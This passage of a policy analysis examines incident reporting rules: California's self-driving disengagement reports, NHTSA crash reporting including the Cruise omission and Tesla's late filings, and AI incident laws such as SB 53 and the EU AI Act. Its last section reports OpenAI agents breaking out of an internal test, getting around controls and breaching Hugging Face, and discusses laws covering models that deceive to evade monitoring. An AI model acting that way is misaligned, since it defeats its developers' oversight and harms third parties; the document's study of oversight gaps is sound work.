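If company A's engineers halve every type of takeover the next year, its rate falls to 1.0. That is still five times company B's rate, although company A's cars are now safer. If company A instead adopted company B's rule, it could cut its published rate by 90% without changing its cars.

According to Jalopnik, Nissan left out disengagements at the start and end of a drive, while the chipmaker Nvidia included them.

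### How the reports became a safety ranking

In 2016, Bosch reported 1,467 disengagements per 1,000 miles and Waymo reported 0.2, making Bosch's rate roughly 7,500 times higher. Harris warned readers not to conclude that Waymo's cars were thousands of times safer. The two companies counted disengagements differently and used their permits for different purposes. Bosch drove only 983 miles in three cars, probably to collect data for particular projects, whereas Waymo ran a large general testing programme. Waymo also told the DMV that it drove mostly on suburban streets in and around Mountain View, which are very different from central San Francisco.

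It isn't clear how to adjust for the type of road. According to Ward (2024), in *Areas of Improvement for Autonomous Vehicles*, a study of the reports up to November 2018 found that cars were less likely to disengage on streets than on freeways. Bloomfield and colleagues expected motorway driving to produce fewer disengagements than crowded city streets.

Test drivers also affect the disengagement numbers. Ward cites another study, covering reports up to 2020, in which drivers initiated 80% of disengagements because they felt uncomfortable with a manoeuvre or were being careful. A company's disengagement rate could therefore fall because its drivers had come to trust the car, even if the car hadn't improved.

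The written descriptions do little to clarify these differences. Ward analysed 6,584 disengagements from the 2023 reports and found only 312 distinct descriptions, each used 21 times on average, because manufacturers generally reused their own templates. Other researchers had tried to turn the reports into virtual driving tests, but many descriptions had too little detail to reconstruct what happened.

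When the California DMV published the 2018 reports, it said they were "not intended to compare one company with another". News outlets compared the companies anyway. 9to5Mac ran the headline *Apple ranks worst in self-driving car disengagements, California DMV data shows*, and *Waymo autonomous vehicles leave Apple in the dust* (Crowe, 2019) drew a similar contrast. Apple's rate in these rankings, about 872 disengagements per 1,000 miles, evidently combined a period when Apple counted everything with one when it counted very little, so it described neither period accurately.

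Companies also used the figures to promote themselves. Waymo (2019) announced that its disengagement rate had dropped to 0.09 per 1,000 miles and said the reports help the state understand how well a self-driving car does its job. Comparing a company's rates over time is safer than comparing them with a competitor's, but only if the company's counting rule, roads and drivers stay much the same.

Once the public treats disengagement reports as a ranking, a company has a reason to count fewer disengagements and to let the car continue in situations where a more cautious company would tell its driver to take over. Apple's policy of early takeovers presumably made its tests safer, but it contributed to the company's last-place ranking.

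Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*, argue that this mistake is common in judging AI systems. A regulator collects data to monitor each company, and other people then use it to compare companies. A fair comparison requires an event that measures safety, an equal opportunity for that event to occur, similar driving conditions, and the same recording method. The disengagement reports didn't reliably meet any of these requirements. Even an honest count would have failed the first, because a disengagement can mean either that a car was dangerous or that its driver was careful.

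### What the rule never covered

Some driving fell outside the rule, so a company could leave it out of its reports without misclassifying any events. Tesla is the best-known example. For 2016, it reported 182 disengagements in about 550 miles, almost all of them from four cars over one long weekend in October, when Harris suggests Tesla may have been filming a promotional video. Reuters' *Musk touts California robotaxis but Tesla does nothing to get permits* (2026) reports that Tesla logged no autonomous test miles in California from 2020 to 2025.

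During those years, Tesla customers were using software called "Full Self-Driving" on public roads. Tesla told the DMV in late 2020 that this was a Level 2 system, which assists a driver who must supervise it constantly. In one letter, quoted in Axios' *Tesla says "Full Self-Driving" software doesn't actually make cars autonomous* (2021), Tesla listed construction zones and emergency vehicles among the things the software couldn't recognise or respond to. In its disengagement filing for 2020, quoted in The Deep Dive, Tesla said it hadn't operated any autonomous vehicles "as defined by California law".

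The DMV's reports exclude systems below Level 3, the first level at which the car can drive without constant supervision. If Tesla was right to classify its software below Level 3, it had nothing to report. If a Waymo test driver grabbed the wheel to stop the car hitting a barrier, the event could appear in a public report, but the same action by a Tesla owner wouldn't. State senator Lena Gonzalez, who had seen videos of Tesla's software but couldn't verify them, had to write to the DMV to ask whether the trials endangered the public.

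The reports also excluded disengagements in simulations, on private roads and in other states. Uber abandoned a pilot in San Francisco rather than apply for a permit, then tested in Arizona and Pennsylvania, where it didn't have to report disengagements. Companies that stayed in California could still wait a long time before filing their first report, which covered the period from the date of the permit to November of the following year. Apple's first report therefore included events that were already 20 months old.

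The biggest gap was in data on the commercial service that millions of people were using. The public had disengagement data on prototypes with trained drivers behind the wheel, but a company needs a deployment permit to charge passengers for driverless rides, and it didn't have to report disengagements by vehicles operating under one. Waymo's cars carried passengers for 32.3 million miles in California between 2023 and September 2025, according to the California State Assembly's briefing. Most of those miles were presumably under its deployment permit.

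Many of the problems with driverless cars in San Francisco weren't clearly disengagements. A car could stop in a traffic lane and block a bus or a fire engine while its software was still running, so there may have been no deactivation to report. In January 2023, the city's transportation authority described emergency calls about cars that had blocked traffic for minutes to hours. The authority thought these calls represented only a fraction of such stops, because most came late at night, when few people were around to notice, and many witnesses wouldn't think to call.

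According to the briefing, the DMV knew about stalled cars only through social media and news reports. Although it had a mandatory reporting system, it therefore depended on much the same sources as the AI Incident Database. It had little chance of learning about a car that blocked a quiet street at 3 a.m., when few people were around to post about it.

### The rules of April 2026

The DMV adopted new rules on 28 April 2026 and is introducing them in stages. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) presents them as a modernisation of data reporting. Four measures replace disengagements:

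| Measure | What triggers a report | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|
| System failure | A person in the car takes over because a malfunction prevents the system from driving reliably | Cars with a driver, in testing and deployment |
| Immobilisation | A car is stuck in a traffic lane until somebody retrieves it or drives it, on the spot or remotely | Driverless testing and deployment |
| Hard braking | A car loses at least 3 metres per second of speed (about 7 mph) while braking harder than 5 m/s² for at least half a second, on a road with a limit of 35 mph or more | Testing, with or without a driver |
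| Mileage | All driving | Testing and deployment |

Companies must also pass on any notice that police issue to them for a traffic violation, and report crashes whichever permit they hold.

The new measures fix several of the old problems. Commercial services now have to report immobilisations, including how long each car was stuck and whether it blocked an emergency vehicle. Mileage data allows incidents to be measured against how much the whole fleet drives. Reporting hard braking requires almost no judgement, because a car's own sensors can detect it. Hard braking is also relevant to safety, since rear-end collisions made up 58% of the crashes reported to the DMV from 2018 to 2022.

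But the precise thresholds create new gaps. Hard braking on a street with a 25 mph limit doesn't count, although robotaxis spend much of their time on such streets. A car that blocks a lane for 20 minutes and then drives itself away doesn't count as immobilised, even if a remote worker advised it. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars stopped 1,593 times for at least two minutes. They eventually completed their trips, so many of those stops might not have qualified under the new definition.

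Whether a disengagement counts as a "system failure" still depends on the company's judgement. Suppose the software works normally but wrongly predicts that a cyclist will stop, and the test driver brakes. Under the old rule, this could count as a takeover required for safe operation. Under the new one, the company has to decide whether a bad prediction is a malfunction. That decision could matter a great deal, because Ward attributed 1,926 of the 2023 disengagements to incorrect predictions that led to poor motion planning.

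Events in November 2026 show how all four measures could miss a serious problem. *No Mo’ Waymo on California Freeways CA DMV Bans Waymo Fwy Driving* (Walford, 2026) reports that three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on a freeway near Burlingame on 5 November. The next day, a Waymo tried to get past patrol cars that were holding back traffic in San Francisco, and a video of it spread on social media. On 11 November, the DMV barred the company's driverless cars from every freeway in the state, calling their operation there an "imminent hazard to public safety".

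Waymo said the construction-zone encounters caused no collisions or injuries. The cars had no test driver to take over, and hard-braking reports don't apply to a deployed service. Unless a car became stuck, mileage would have been the only one of the four measures to record anything. A police officer could have issued a notice, and the DMV can now demand information about a particular incident, but someone has to notice the incident first. The new rules also let the DMV restrict a company's roads, hours or fleet size, whereas previously it could only suspend or revoke a permit.

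### Too many reports or too few?

California's DMV abolished disengagement reporting because it thought the reports contained too many unimportant events. The department argued in its *Final Statement of Reasons* that the requirement "did not provide meaningful safety insights". People commenting on the draft rules had asked it to require reports of system failures instead of disengagements, partly to spare companies from reporting routine events. Tesla separately complained about "overly burdensome reporting requirements" for crashes and other failures.

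The advocacy group Consumer Watchdog accused some companies of obscuring important information in their 2017 reports, which explained disengagements with phrases such as "unwanted maneuver" and "perception discrepancies". The DMV evidently wanted more detail too, because it required eight companies to file supplements. *Mutual Benefit* (Goedicke, Chyi and colleagues, 2024) argues that companies should have to share detailed data on disengagements, near-crashes and crashes. Tests on public roads expose people to risks they haven't agreed to, it argues, so the public should get some of the knowledge in return.

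There is evidence for both complaints. Dangerous disengagements would be hard to find among Apple's first 76,557, while Cruise's "qualifying" disengagements may have left out nearly all of them. An unclear definition can lead one company to report too many disengagements and another to report too few.

The DMV's explanation also describes the old rule inaccurately. The department wrote that the rule had covered "any deactivation of autonomous mode, including precautionary or routine interventions". But the rule's definition covered only deactivations that followed a failure or were needed for safe operation. If the rule had covered every deactivation, Waymo would have broken it thousands of times a year, yet the DMV kept publishing Waymo's reports. Waymo's method fits the definition better than Apple's original method, which fits the DMV's description. After more than a decade of mandatory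 reports, the DMV and some companies still seemed to disagree about what the companies had to report.

The DMV could have kept the old data and made it more useful. For example, it could have required companies to report every takeover in a standard electronic format, with separate categories for planned handovers, precautionary takeovers and failures. Analysts could then have ignored the routine events, and a company that moved awkward cases into the "precautionary" category would still have left a record for an auditor to find. Companies would have spent more on this than on filing a short list, but much less than they would have in 2014, when fewer of the records would have been easy to process automatically.

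### What AI developers could do with a similar rule

Suppose a law required AI developers to report whenever a person had to stop an agent for safety reasons. One developer might count every task that a user cancelled, while another might count only cases in which its reviewers concluded that the agent would have caused damage. The second developer would look far safer, and journalists would probably rank the two as they ranked Waymo and Apple.

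An ambiguous definition also weakens the penalty for hiding an incident. In the break-even model, a company that conceals an incident risks an extra loss, K, if it comes out. A company that classified the incident as not reportable can cite the law's wording in its defense, so its expected K is smaller. Raising the fine without clarifying the definition may therefore achieve little.

AI developers could report some events that their logs record automatically, such as an agent using a login that nobody had given it, much as cars record hard braking. Such triggers are easier to check than a judgement about safety, but they cover only the failures that somebody anticipated. A broader requirement to report other dangerous behaviour would catch some of the rest, but it would bring back the ambiguity of "safe operation". Inspectors would then need to read the reports and also sample the events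 that companies had decided not to report.

Changes in counting method are easier to deal with. A regulator could make each developer publish its counting rule and, whenever the rule changes, report one year's figures under both the old and new rules. If Apple had done this for the second half of 2018, readers could have seen how much of the 6,200-fold fall came from the new definition and how much, if any, from better cars.

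Developers would also have to report how much their AI agents are used, which is harder to define than it is for cars. Miles differ in difficulty between suburban roads and city traffic, but an agent's tasks vary more, from renaming a file to managing a company's servers. A developer could halve its incident rate by adding millions of trivial tasks to the total, which would be much cheaper than driving millions of extra miles.

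## Did compulsory crash reporting for self-driving cars close the gap?

Since June 2021, companies have had to report certain crashes involving self-driving and driver-assistance systems to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator. The requirement probably captures most serious crashes of driverless fleets, whose operators monitor their cars closely. It works much less well for privately owned cars with driver-assistance software, because the manufacturer may never hear about a crash.

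A crash is harder to leave out of a report than a disengagement. Usually only the company knows when a test driver takes the wheel. If a car hits a cyclist, the cyclist also knows, and there may be a police report, an insurance claim and a bystander's video, any of which could reveal the omission to the regulator.

### What companies have to report

NHTSA served its rule, the Standing General Order, on 108 companies in 2021, according to Inside Global Tech's *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Automated Vehicle Crash Reporting* (2021). The current version names 106. The order covers automated driving systems (Levels 3 to 5) and Level 2 systems, which a driver must supervise.

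The definitions leave companies less room for judgement than California's term "safe operation" did. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) defines a crash as any physical impact with another road user or property that results, or allegedly results, in damage, injury or death. A car that brakes suddenly and causes two other vehicles to collide also counts as involved in a crash, even if nothing touches it.

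A crash is reportable only if the system was on at some point in the 30 seconds before impact. A company therefore cannot leave out a crash just because the software handed over control at the last moment. Tesla uses a five-second window in its own safety statistics, according to a letter from two senators published by the Office of Senator Markey (2026).

The deadline runs from when the company has "notice" of the crash, meaning information about it from any source, including a news story or a lawsuit. The company must report even if it hasn't verified the information.

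NHTSA has amended the order three times. The 2023 amendment included some changes that the industry had wanted, according to Ballard Spahr (2023), a law firm. The third amendment took effect on 16 June 2025 and removed more:

| Event | Before June 2025 | Since June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Death, hospital treatment, or a pedestrian, cyclist or similar road user hit | Report within 1 day, update within 10 | Report within 5 days |
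| Airbag inflates | 5 days | 5 days |
| A vehicle needs towing | 5 days | 5 days, but not for Level 2 systems |
| Any other crash of an automated driving system | Monthly report | Monthly report only if damage probably exceeds $1,000, no other vehicle was involved, or the self-driving car hit something |
| Several companies know about one crash | Each reports | One reports, unless the others have different information |
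| No crashes that month | Company confirms this | No report |

NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements* justify the longer deadline by saying that the one-day rule forced companies to keep staff available at weekends, while the agency often didn't follow up for several days. They add that most companies contacted the agency directly after especially noteworthy crashes.

The reduced paperwork probably does little to make companies more candid. NHTSA expects 9,574 reports a year, including updates, at a total labour cost of about $2.4 million, or roughly $250 per report. In the break-even model, filing costs hardly affect whether a company reports.

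The crashes that no longer have to be reported are a bigger loss. For example, a manufacturer no longer has to report a crash in which a driver using a Level 2 system hits a barrier and needs a tow truck, if no airbag inflates and nobody goes to hospital. Nor does an operator have to report a light knock to a stationary driverless car, even if the car had stopped somewhere dangerous. Consumer Reports' *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program* welcomed the order's survival but criticised NHTSA for doing little about underreporting.

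NHTSA left the rules unchanged in 2026. Its *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), published in May, rejects a proposal to include near misses because this would increase the burden on companies. The agency said "fender bender" reports were less likely to give it anything to act on. It plans to turn the order, which otherwise expires in 2028, into a permanent regulation.

### What the counts leave out

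Self-driving companies reported 927 crashes to NHTSA in the 12 months before June 2026, according to the California State Assembly. Since 2021 they had reported 218 crashes with injuries, seven of them serious, and two deaths. Most of the crashes happened in California, followed by Arizona and Texas.

NHTSA assumes in its workload forecast that automated driving systems will have 5,425 crashes a year, almost six times the number reported. The forecast is an estimate for planning paperwork, not a count from another source, so the difference doesn't mean that companies concealed 4,500 crashes.

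Before the order, manufacturers sent NHTSA quarterly reports about some deaths and injuries, but only when someone had alleged a defect, and the reports didn't identify cars with automation. The order gave NHTSA reports of individual crashes that it could investigate. For example, NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) records that crash reports prompted an investigation of Tesla's "Full Self-Driving" software (FSD), covering about 2.4 million cars.

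The reports are much less useful for comparing companies. On the web page where it publishes the data, *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, NHTSA warns that manufacturers differ widely in how they learn about crashes. Suppose two carmakers each have 200 reportable Level 2 crashes. One receives data automatically from its cars and learns of 180, while the other relies on customers and learns of 40. The first will appear to have more than four times as many crashes, although both report every crash they know about.

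Duplicates can push the count up, because one crash can lead to several updates, or to reports from both the carmaker and the software developer. NHTSA assigns a shared number to reports of the same incident, but this can fail if somebody enters the vehicle's identification number incorrectly. The 2025 amendment should reduce this problem.

Many entries are unverified, because companies have to report allegations before they can check them. A company must send an update if it learns more, but it doesn't have to investigate. Some companies have recorded Level 2 driver-assistance systems as automated driving systems, or the reverse, which puts those crashes in the wrong total.

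Companies don't have to report mileage or the number of cars in use, so the federal data can't show any company's crash rate per mile.

Companies can also ask NHTSA to withhold three items from the public: the software version, whether the car was operating in conditions it was designed for, and the written account of what happened. Without that account, a reader may learn that a car hit a fixed object and its airbags inflated, but not why it crashed. The senators' letter describes Tesla as the only company that regularly redacts crash details. NHTSA still sees the full report, so the redactions hinder outside researchers more than the regulator.

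### The crashes Ford didn't know about

In early 2024, two Ford cars using BlueCruise, a Level 2 system, hit stationary vehicles at night on highways in San Antonio and Philadelphia. Both crashes were fatal. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent agency that investigates serious crashes, studied them together and listed "inadequate manufacturer awareness of crash events" among the safety issues (NTSB, 2026).

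According to Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems*, Ford learned about the San Antonio crash from a social media post two weeks later, and about the Philadelphia crash after a month, when NTSB investigators contacted the company. Ford already received data from its cars to evaluate BlueCruise, but those programmes "were never intended" to meet the reporting rules. The NTSB found that they didn't transmit basic signs of a crash, such as an airbag deployment.

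The deadline starts only when the company has notice of a crash, so these delays didn't in themselves break the rule. The definition of notice can reward a manufacturer for collecting less data, because a carmaker that installs automatic crash alerts will have more crashes to report, more deadlines it could miss and a worse-looking total.

Consumer Reports proposed requiring any manufacturer technically able to receive crash data to identify and report crashes. NHTSA kept its existing definition of notice, pointing out that notice can come from any source, not only the car. That definition covers a company that ignores a customer's complaint, but it doesn't help if nobody complains. The NTSB made a more direct recommendation, that new Level 2 cars be required to notify the manufacturer automatically of any crash that meets NHTSA's criteria.

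### What Cruise told regulators

On the night of 2 October 2023, a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The car hit her, stopped, and then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet.

The crash was impossible to overlook, and Cruise contacted regulators the next day. But its first written reports to NHTSA left out the dragging. California's DMV said Cruise had shown its officials a video that ended when the car first stopped. The DMV learned from another government agency that the car had moved again, and received the full video on 13 October.

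Cruise disputed this account and said it had shown the DMV the whole video. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise hired to investigate, concluded in January 2024 that employees had meant to show regulators the full video, but that a poor internet connection had probably kept some regulators from seeing it clearly. The employees hadn't mentioned the dragging aloud. Even on this more favourable account, Cruise knew about the dragging, the most important fact about its car's behaviour, and didn't make sure its regulators knew about it.

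Four authorities took action:

| Authority | Action | Date |
|---|---|---|
| California DMV | Suspended Cruise's permits to operate without a driver | October 2023 |
| California Public Utilities Commission | $112,500 penalty | June 2024 |
| NHTSA | $1.5 million penalty | September 2024 |
| US Department of Justice | $500,000 criminal fine | November 2024 |

The criminal fine was part of an agreement in which prosecutors deferred charges and Cruise admitted submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation.

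Cruise's conduct shows a limit of requiring reports when an observable event occurs. Cruise filed the report that the injury made compulsory, so counting missing reports would not have revealed the problem. The report left out information, and finding the omission required the video and communication between two agencies.

### Fines or the permit?

The three fines total about $2.1 million, which is small for a company with a robotaxi fleet. Losing its permits hurt Cruise far more. The company never regained permission to carry passengers without a driver, and in late 2024 General Motors decided to stop funding the service.

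The break-even model roughly illustrates the difference. Suppose a full account of the crash would have cost Cruise $100 million in lost business and lawsuits, and getting caught hiding it would have cost the same plus the penalties. Both the $100 million and the value of the permits are invented.

| Situation | Cost of full report | Cost if hidden and exposed | Break-even chance |
|---|---|---|---|
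| Fines only | $100 million | $102.1 million | 98% |
| Hiding also costs the permits | $100 million | $1.1 billion | 9% |
| Full report also leads to a long suspension | $500 million | $1.1 billion | 45% |

If fines had been the only penalty, Cruise would have gained from hiding the dragging unless it was almost certain to be caught. The threat of losing its permits could have removed that incentive, but only if disclosing the dragging would have protected them.

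A full report might not have prevented the suspension, because the DMV also gave the safety of the cars as a reason for it. In October 2021, a test car from another company, Pony.ai, hit a road divider and a traffic sign while driving itself. After the crash was reported, the DMV quickly withdrew Pony.ai's driverless permit. By the end of 2022 the company could test again, but only with a safety driver.

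On the other hand, Pony.ai returned to the road and Cruise's robotaxis didn't. In August 2023, after Cruise cars had blocked emergency responders and one had collided with a fire engine, the DMV settled for a voluntary 50% cut in the fleet. Cruise could reasonably have hoped for similar treatment if it had been open about October's crash. These cases aren't conclusive, though, because nobody was dragged under Pony.ai's car and General Motors had commercial reasons to leave the robotaxi business.

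The DMV's new power to restrict a fleet without suspending its permit could make the threat of penalties more effective, because the agency can respond to an honest report with a smaller penalty and keep the largest one for concealment.

The threat doesn't apply to manufacturers of Level 2 systems, because those systems don't need a self-driving permit. Their main penalty for late or missing crash reports is a fine from NHTSA.

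### Tesla's late reports

In August 2025, NHTSA opened an inquiry into Tesla because it had submitted many crash reports several months or more after the crashes. The rules required Tesla to submit most of them within one or five days of receiving notice of the crash. According to NHTSA (2025), Tesla submitted many of the late reports in a single batch and others gradually. Tesla blamed a data collection problem, which it said it had fixed.

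NHTSA's *Information Request ID AQ25002-01*, a letter sent to Tesla in October 2025, lists about 120 potentially late reports. NHTSA asked when Tesla first had notice of each crash, which computer outages might have affected reporting, and whether faulty parts had prevented cars from sending data. For some crashes, Tesla had given its source as an "Internal Data Process Review", and NHTSA asked what employees had done to find them.

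Whether the reports broke the rule may depend on where the data was. If a faulty part kept a car from sending data, Tesla could argue that it had no notice of the crash until it heard about it some other way. That argument is weaker if the data had reached Tesla's servers and the company's software failed to flag it, because notice under the rule includes electronic information from internal sources.

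The possible fine is much larger than the one Cruise paid. The law allows up to $27,874 per violation per day, with a maximum of about $139.4 million for a related series of violations. At the full daily rate, a company would reach that maximum after about 5,000 days of violations, for example if NHTSA counted 120 late reports separately and they averaged six weeks late.

On 21 November 2025, the day its response was due, Tesla asked NHTSA to keep the marked parts confidential "in perpetuity". In its *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2025), the company argued that the material would reveal how its cars transmit data and how it finds and investigates incidents. Those details may well be commercially valuable, but outsiders would need them to judge whether the delays resulted from a technical fault or a choice.

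NHTSA doesn't appear to have announced a finding or a penalty by early December 2026, more than 15 months after it opened the inquiry. A company deciding how much to spend on its reporting systems will consider how likely a fine is and how soon it would come, as well as its maximum size.

The inquiry shows that NHTSA checks the reports. It could identify late ones by comparing the crash date with the submission date, but it needs another source to find crashes that a company never reports. In the same letter, it asked why Tesla hadn't reported a crash that killed four people, which *The Independent* had covered a month earlier. Tesla may not have been required to report that crash, since the software may not have been on.

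### How complete are the reports?

To estimate how many crashes are missing, researchers would need to match the federal reports with records from a source other than the manufacturer. Police reports are an obvious choice for driverless cars, which officers can recognise. They are less useful for Level 2 systems, because an officer usually can't tell whether the software was on. Insurance claims have the same weakness, although insurers also hear about minor crashes that never involve the police.

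California provides another list, since companies must also report crashes to its DMV. The April 2026 rules require them to use the federal format, even if NHTSA abolishes its order. Matching the two lists could reveal careless omissions, but not crashes that a company concealed from both agencies or never discovered, because the same company supplies both lists.

When NHTSA investigated traffic violations by Tesla's FSD, its letter to the company cited 62 complaints, four media reports and only 14 reports under the compulsory reporting order. An investigator who relied on the compulsory reports alone would have missed much of the evidence. The counts don't amount to a reporting rate of 14 out of 80, because the order doesn't cover a car that runs a red light without hitting anything, and several sources may describe the same event.

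Many ordinary crashes also go unreported. NHTSA researchers estimated in 2023 that police records omit about 60% of crashes that damage only property and 32% of those that injure someone. Operators of driverless fleets have cameras and sensors on every car, so they probably miss a much smaller share of their own crashes.

Comparing police records of human drivers' crashes directly with driverless fleets' reports is unfair to driverless cars. Suppose human drivers and a driverless fleet both have ten property-damage crashes per million miles. Police records would include about four of the human drivers' crashes, while the fleet might report all ten and appear two and a half times as dangerous. The 2025 amendment partly offsets this by excluding some minor crashes, so researchers have to match the types of crash as well as adjust for missing reports.

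Lin and colleagues describe a more careful study by Kusano and colleagues, which compared Waymo's crash rate over 7.14 million driverless miles with human benchmarks. The study required mileage data that only Waymo could supply, which makes it harder to replicate independently. It also measured how often Waymo's cars crash, so it doesn't show what share of crashes the company reports.

### Why the same order works better for robotaxis

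Robotaxi operators and Level 2 manufacturers face nearly the same rules for serious crashes, and the same maximum fine. The biggest difference is how they find out about crashes. A robotaxi operator expects to hear at once when one of its cars hits something, whereas Ford learned of a crash from a social media post. Clear definitions and a fine therefore weren't enough to make a company without crash alerts report promptly.

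A company that usually collects good data can still lose the data from the crashes that matter most. The Office of Senator Markey points out that a severe crash can destroy the equipment that transmits the data, so Tesla's automated system may receive nothing. A second source is especially valuable for severe crashes, because police and journalists are most likely to notice them.

Of the three features, the second source probably did the most to expose missing information. It revealed the dragging in San Francisco, and it was how Ford learned of both its fatal crashes. An observable trigger made those sources possible because people outside the company could notice it. The evidence for sanctions is weaker. The loss of Cruise's permits gave other operators a strong reason to be candid, but there is no good measure of whether they were, and the Tesla inquiry has not yet established that a manufacturer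 will be penalized for late reports.

A reporting rule for AI agents couldn't rely on victims as the second source, because most of those affected in 2026 didn't notice.

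## What do mandatory reporting thresholds for AI catch and miss?

California has required developers of the most capable AI models to report certain incidents since January 2026. New York and Illinois will do the same from January 2027, and the European Union has its own reporting rule. But none of these rules clearly covered any of the five AI agent incidents of 2026 described earlier. The state laws mostly apply only after a death or an injury, and lawyers disagree about whether the EU's rule covers a model that breaks out of a test.

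### Who has to report, and what

A reporting threshold is the type or severity of event that makes a report mandatory. The three states share one threshold, and the two articles of the EU's AI Act share another.

| Rule | Who reports | Trigger | Deadline | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Frontier developers | "Critical safety incident" | 15 days from discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | January 2026 |
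| New York, RAISE Act | Frontier developers | Essentially the same as California's | 72 hours | January 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Frontier developers | Essentially the same as California's | 72 hours | January 2027 |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models | "Serious incident" | "Without undue delay" | August 2025, enforceable since 2 August 2026 |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants | "Serious incident" | 15 days at most, 10 for a death, 2 for critical infrastructure | In practice, probably December 2027 |

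Under SB 53, a frontier developer is a company that has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. These companies report incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, which must also accept reports from the public. The reports are exempt from public-records requests, but the office must publish an anonymised summary each year from 2027. *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026) puts the maximum fine at $1 million per violation, for companies with more than $500 million in revenue.

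New York's RAISE Act sets the same maximum fine for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. It also created an agency, DIGIT, to monitor incidents and enforce the law (Matias and Zhang, 2026, *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*). Illinois also requires a yearly audit by an outside firm.

In the EU, reports under Article 55 go to the AI Office, part of the European Commission, which can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales. Reports under Article 73 go to national authorities. The EU has postponed many of its rules for high-risk systems. One of them, a duty to assess a system's effect on fundamental rights before using it, now applies from 2 December 2027 (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). Article 73 will presumably have little effect until the rules that define high-risk systems apply.

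"Without undue delay" is vague, so the EU's Code of Practice adds deadlines. Developers can sign the code to show that they comply with the Act, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have done so. Signatories promise to file a first report within two days of learning that their model was involved in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, within five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, within ten for a death, and within 15 for other serious harm. They can send the details later.

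### Why California's trigger missed the Hugging Face breach

SB 53 lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

- unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), or their theft or alteration, that results in death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

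A catastrophic risk is, roughly, a risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage.

California officials said the break-in at Hugging Face didn't meet the threshold (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Nobody was hurt, and there is no sign of damage on that scale, so only the fourth category could have applied. OpenAI's agents got around its controls, but the law also requires deception aimed at the developer and a materially higher risk of catastrophe, and a company could dispute either.

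Only the fourth category can cover a near miss, and it also depends most on the developer's judgement. Like "safe operation" in California's disengagement rule, "materially increased" risk has no numerical threshold. A developer that decides an event falls short of that standard files nothing, so the state may never learn that the developer made a decision it could check.

Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, thinks the narrower law was a mistake. His earlier bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required a report within 72 hours of an incident that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, for example because a model had acted on its own in a way no user had requested. The Hugging Face breach would have been much more likely to qualify under that bill than under SB 53, although OpenAI could still have disputed whether the breach demonstrably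 increased the risk.

OpenAI opposed SB 53 before it passed but in August asked California to strengthen it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). In September, Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new safety plans that revive parts of SB 1047 (CalMatters, 2026, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*). The order doesn't change the definition in the statute. At the end of November, *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) still described that definition as narrow and concluded that no escape by an AI agent had clearly met it.

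### Did EU law require OpenAI to report?

OpenAI told the AI Office about the Hugging Face breach. Lawyers dispute whether it had to, for two separate reasons.

One dispute is over what counts as a serious incident. On a narrow reading, the breach led to none of the harms the AI Act lists, such as death or serious harm to property. Fischer and Presta say the Act's definition arguably doesn't cover the breach.

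On a broader reading, a serious cyberattack is enough to require a report. The Commission's guidance includes cybersecurity breaches, but it isn't binding. The Code of Practice also supports this reading, since its five-day deadline for reporting such breaches would make little sense if they didn't count. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* (Herbosch, 2026) also considers the breach reportable, but warns that future incidents may not be. The broader reading seems stronger for companies that signed the code.

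The other dispute is whether the Act covers testing. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), a Chinese legal commentary, points out that the reporting duty depends on a company placing a model on the EU market. OpenAI's agents broke out during an internal test. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity".

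Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) relays the opposing view from the same Euronews report. An unnamed Commission official agreed that the AI Office wouldn't enforce the Act "in the testing phase", but said it could do so once a model had escaped and affected the EU market. Hugging Face operates worldwide, and the breach affected customers in the EU. The Commission compares the escape to a virus leaking from a laboratory. The comparison is a good argument for covering escaped models, but it doesn't show that the Act already covers them.

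By early December the Commission hadn't opened formal proceedings against OpenAI or Anthropic, although many news stories say the EU is investigating them. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the AI Office sent those requests to model developers on 24 August, three weeks after it gained enforcement powers. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily handed over documents about their incidents, and that the office judged these insufficient before it requested more. In November, according to Uuk, the Commission also wanted to know how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed.

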